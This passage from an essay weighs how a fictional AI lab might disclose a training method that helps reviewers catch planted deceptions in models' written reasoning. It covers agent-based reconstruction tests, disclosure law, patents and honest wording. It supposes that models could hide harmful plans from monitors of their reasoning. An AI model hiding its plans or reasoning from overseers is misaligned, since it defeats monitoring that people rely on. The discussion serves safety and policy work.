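Livermore's Nth Country Experiment was a test of this kind, but of the published literature rather than a draft. The publication rules of MIRI and Conjecture rely on people's judgement instead.

The lab could hire two engineers who do not know the method to try to reconstruct it from the draft, but if they succeed, they will know the secret. AI agents are cheaper, and the lab can erase their work. It should run an open-weight model on its own processors, because using a competitor's AI service would give that competitor the draft and any successful reconstruction.

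Each agent gets the draft, the lab's earlier publications, a small model to train and a fixed budget. Other agents get everything except the draft. If they do equally well, the draft gives nothing away, though the method may be easy to rediscover. The lab can score each attempt with a formula adapted from a benchmark described below:

share recovered = (result without the method − rebuilt result) / (result without the method − result with the method)

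The lab should calculate this separately for compute and for safety. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute without the step and 80 with it. Agents given all eight sentences, but not the appendix, build a version that takes 86 units, so they recover 14/20, or 70%, of the saving. Reviewers catch 68 deceptions by the agents' model, so the agents recover only 7/33, or 21%, of the safety improvement. That draft would be worse than its disclosure levels suggest, because it would give competitors most of the compute saving but little of the safety improvement.

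The lab then tests a version containing only the sentences marked "publish". The agents now recover 10% of the saving and 6% of the safety improvement, while agents without a draft recover 5% and 3%. The lab decides it can publish this version.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI agents gain from different kinds of description. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next record. Some agents received no hint, while others received pseudocode, a description in words, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these.

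Without hints, the agents recovered at most 20% of the improvement on average. With pseudocode, which outlines the program's steps, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%. With only a description in words, it recovered between 16% and 26%, depending on how it searched for solutions, so the pseudocode gave away much more. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents would probably recover more. Some of the tested models may also have been trained on the winning code, which would make the scores too high.

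More recent results show that agents still reproduce few papers without code. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that its strongest agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of machine learning papers that had released code, data and weights. It reproduced 27% of papers for which it had to train the model first, and 12% of those for which it had no code. These were different sets of papers, so the gaps may not be due to the missing material alone. A competitor could also use a stronger agent.

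Developers are also building agents for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) argues that most agents have trained on well-specified problems, whereas replication requires them to work out missing details. It presents Faraday, an agent trained to do this, and 310 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a figure it has not seen from a paper. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) provides instructions that anyone can add to the commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code to make them replicate papers. A lab that tests its draft with an ordinary agent may therefore underestimate how much a competitor could reproduce from it.

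An agent might also succeed because it recognises the lab's earlier work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) checked for something similar by asking agents to identify studies from anonymised files, and they rarely could. The lab could remove its name from the draft and ask the agents which lab wrote it. A correct answer would suggest that they were drawing on the lab's earlier papers, which a competitor's agents could also do.

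A few failed attempts prove little. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, three attempts will all fail 73% of the time, but twenty will all fail only 12% of the time. In the speedrunning benchmark, an average run took about ten hours on eight processors. At $3 per processor-hour, twenty such runs would cost $4,800. Doing twenty runs for each of two drafts and for a version without a draft would cost $14,400, plus the cost of human reviewers to look for deceptions.

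Passing the test does not make a draft safe for long. An agent may fail to rebuild the method because it is weak, even if the draft reveals enough for a stronger agent to succeed. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, generally did worse with a single hint than with none. The lab should repeat the test whenever a much stronger agent appears, and publish the method early if agents can rebuild it from what is already public.

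### When the verdicts change

The announcement, the deception figures and the warning about missed deceptions are worth publishing in every case below. Whether to publish the other five items depends on the circumstances.

| Sentence about | Original case | No efficiency gain | Rival close behind | Imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute saving | Show to an evaluator | Nothing to report | Publish later | Publish |
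| Direction | Show to an evaluator | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Full procedure | Publish later | Publish | Publish later, within weeks | Publish |
| Specialist job | Withhold | Publish | Publish later | Publish |
| Hash | Publish | Not needed | Publish | Not needed |

Without the efficiency gain, copying the technique can hardly speed up AI development, so even a small chance that a competitor uses the safety part justifies publication. The lab may still want to keep the technique secret so that it can sell faithful reasoning as an exclusive feature. That would be a business reason, and the lab should not present the secrecy as a safety measure.

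If a rival is close behind, secrecy protects the lab's lead for a few weeks at most. The hash becomes more urgent because the rival may soon claim credit. The lab should also release the procedure as soon as its monitoring tools are usable. Publication could do more good if the rival would otherwise find only the saving. But the lab will rarely know how close the rival is. It should not treat a rumour as proof, but it could check whether nine months still makes sense if the expected lead is halved.

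The imminent danger might be that models already on sale have begun to hide harmful plans that the step would expose. The lab should then give the procedure to the affected developers immediately and publish it within days, without waiting for an evaluator. It would have to say that nobody outside the lab had checked the results. The lab would no longer have a good reason to keep the saving secret, since anyone with the procedure could measure it, and knowing about it would encourage developers to act quickly.

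### What the law requires

The disclosure laws in force or about to take effect at the end of 2026 mainly concern developers much larger than the invented lab.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign it and whose models pose "systemic risk" |
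| What they publish | A report on each new model and, for the larger companies, a safety framework | The same | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What they may remove | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
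| Whether they must explain removals | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, on the same terms | The measure on public summaries does not require it |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires little disclosure from covered companies with lower revenue. Their reports on new models must give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither group has to publish a training method. A company that redacts information must keep the full version for five years.

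New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website has nearly the same wording on redactions as California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only against companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

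The invented lab is well below these thresholds. Suppose it spends $10 million on a training run, at $3 an hour for a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. That buys about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold in both states. Reaching the threshold would cost about $200 million.

The European rules could apply sooner. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the lab would reach that threshold by roughly doubling its budget. The European Commission describes the safety chapter of the Code of Practice as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show they comply with the Act in ways other than following the code, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules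 since 2 August 2026. Even below the threshold, the Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including their training methods, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

The AI Office sees much more than the public does about companies that sign the safety chapter. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires these companies to give the Office a report on each model, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report must cover developments that materially change the risks, such as new architectures that use compute more efficiently, or a chain of thought that has become harder to read. These are only examples, so a company might also have to report a training step that saves a fifth of the compute, even though it isn't an architecture.

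This would affect the invented lab if it licensed the step to a large developer. The licence would have to let the developer describe the step to the AI Office, but should require the developer to remove the details from any public summary.

US law may change. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would override state rules on AI development for three years and add transparency duties for some companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI after the Democrats won both houses in November.

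### Trade secrets and patents

US law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secret has economic value because other people don't know it. Publication ends that protection, and the lab cannot restore it by deleting the page. The lab loses protection only for what it publishes, so it could publish the research direction and still sue a former employee who took the settings. Showing the method to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement keeps the protection, and so does publishing a hash, which reveals nothing. Trade-secret law does not stop a competitor from discovering the method independently or working it out from a product.

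A patent would also protect the lab against independent discovery, but the lab would have to describe the method well enough for others to use it. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the earliest filing date, whether or not they have granted the patent. The United States lets an applicant avoid this by promising not to file in countries that publish at 18 months. An applicant can also withdraw before publication and keep the method secret.

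If the lab filed in January 2027, its application would become public in July 2028, long after its own nine-month limit, so filing would not force it to publish early. A lab that wants European protection has to file before it releases the procedure, because in Europe the inventor's own publication usually rules out a patent. In the United States, an inventor can generally file up to a year after publishing.

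With a patent, the lab could also publish the step and license it for free to any developer that keeps the reasoning faithful and monitors it, which would make followers more likely to use the safety part. But the patent would be hard to enforce, because competitors train their models in private and the lab might never learn that one of them had used the step. Courts may also treat a training method as an abstract idea, which can't be patented, and an application often takes two years or more, by which time the technique may be obsolete.

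If the lab keeps the step secret, a competitor could invent it too and patent it. Publishing the procedure first would normally prevent this, but publishing only a hash of it would not.

### Honesty about what is missing

A lab can withhold a method without deceiving anyone, as long as readers can tell that something is missing. California's rule on explaining redactions is a useful model even for labs it does not cover.

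The lab's draft still claims too much. It says the method "keeps a model's written reasoning faithful", but the lab has shown only that reviewers caught more planted deceptions in small models. With 100 deceptions in the test, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 88% and 97%, and deceptions a model invents itself may be harder to catch. SB 53 exempts statements a developer makes in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A lab asking for the public's trust should meet a higher standard and claim only what its evidence supports.

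After the evaluator has finished, the lab might publish this:

"Our training method makes deception easier to catch in a model's written reasoning. In tests on small models, reviewers caught 94 of 100 planted deceptions with the method and 61 without it. An outside evaluator repeated the comparison using its own set of planted deceptions, and its report is attached. We have withheld the method and some measurements, for commercial reasons and because the monitoring tools the method needs are unfinished. We will publish the method by 1 November 2027, or sooner if someone else does. The hash below commits us to a written description of the method."

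The phrase "some measurements" leaves out compute, though a careful competitor might guess. If a journalist asks whether the method makes training cheaper, the lab can decline to answer, but it must not say no. Declining will reveal less if the lab has always refused to discuss costs.

Publishing false details would be worse than leaving real ones out. A lab might want to publish a wrong setting to waste a competitor's time, but safety researchers would use the same setting. Some would conclude that the technique does not work, while others might trust a model whose reasoning was not faithful. Once anyone discovered the false setting, readers would have no reason to believe the 94 either.

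The main argument against admitting an omission is that it attracts imitators. Gidney raised a similar objection to announcing a secret result with a proof. If a paper notes that it omits one ingredient, competitors know to look for it. In the lab's announcement, such a note adds little to this risk, because anyone who reads that a method exists can already see that the lab has not described it.

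The objection is stronger when a paper would otherwise look complete. Suppose the lab publishes its protocol for reviewing written reasoning and reports that reviewers caught 94 deceptions. Readers would assume the protocol alone produced that result, so the lab would have to mention the secret training step. If it instead reports the 61 deceptions that reviewers caught without the step, the paper is accurate and complete, and other developers can use the protocol without learning that the step exists.
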